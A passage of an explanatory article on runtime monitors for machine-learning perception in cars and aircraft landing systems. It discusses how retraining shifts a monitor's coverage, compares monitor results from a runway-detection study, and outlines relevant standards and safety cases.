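| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavy traffic, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the remaining ones were harder for the monitor to prevent.

An engineer who measured coverage on the second version and reused that figure for the fifth would predict an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the measured rate was 0.174.

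The cars drove very badly, and all five versions came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. In their method, the monitor also could not cause a crash, so including rear-end collisions could improve or worsen the result for either version.

A novelty monitor seems vulnerable to the same effect. Suppose engineers collect the scenes it flags, label them and retrain the driving network on them. The network should improve on the kinds of scene the monitor was good at catching, so a larger share of its remaining errors will be on scenes that look familiar. Retraining would still be sensible, but the old coverage figure would be too optimistic.

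### A worked example from aviation

In the landing study by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors caught nearly half of a runway detector's errors on uncorrupted images. The study uses the counting version of the three measures and treats an image as dangerous if the network misses the runway, reports a false one or draws a box that overlaps the true runway by less than 70%. The team kept all images of the same runway together when dividing the data, because near-identical pictures in both training and testing would have inflated the results.

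They also tested the monitors in pairs, which lets us calculate what each adds to the other two. The figures are percentages of all images.

| Monitor removed from the set of three | Errors no longer caught | Correct outputs no longer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| OOD (image statistics) | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| OMS (network's last layer) | 2.3 | 3.6 |

On these images, the OOD monitor loses almost five correct outputs for each extra error it catches. The OMS monitor catches just as many extra errors but loses only a third as many correct outputs.

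The OOD monitor's rejection rate also rose on the test images. The paper gives 1% as an example cut-off for each of its four image statistics. Even cutting 1% from both ends of all four would reject at most 8% of the training images, but the monitor rejected 19% of the uncorrupted test images. All the test runways were new, and about a fifth of the test images came from positions outside the training range, which may explain the increase.

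The OOD monitor was strongest on corrupted images, but it did not catch every kind of corruption. Under medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught failures on 6.0% of all images, and the OMS monitor on 6.2%. Together they still missed errors on 27.5% of all images. This kind of blur evidently damages the shapes the network needs but leaves the overall image statistics fairly normal.

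The study scores each image separately, so it does not test a whole landing. An aircraft might cope with one rejected image by briefly relying on other instruments, but not with a long run of rejected images. Testing this would require simulating whole approaches, including what the pilot or autopilot does after an alarm.

### Standards and the safety case

Three standards are especially relevant to monitors in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. Grewal and colleagues write that ISO 21448 highlights both unknown external conditions and uncertain internal ones as causes of failure. Weather missing from the training data is an external condition, and a badly trained network is an internal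 one. The results for faulty networks in sunshine suggest that a novelty monitor mainly helps with external conditions.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how a machine-learning component fits into one:

1. Engineers specify the conditions in which the vehicle may operate.
2. They work out how the component could contribute to a hazard and derive its safety requirements from that.
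3. Independent testers check the component against those requirements before deployment.
4. Engineers plan what happens after an alarm, both immediately and when they later fix the cause.
5. The vehicle keeps checking its requirements on the road and logs any violations, so that engineers can keep the safety case up to date.

A usable requirement for a driving monitor might be that it prevents 90% of collisions with unfamiliar obstacles at speeds up to 50 km/h, with no more than one unnecessary stop per 100 hours. An AUROC of 95% on a set of photographs does not show whether the monitor meets either target. Simulated drives with the real fallback could provide evidence for both, but only for the obstacles included in the simulator. Engineers would also need to repeat the drives whenever they retrained the driving network, because the monitor might not be able to catch the network's new mistakes.
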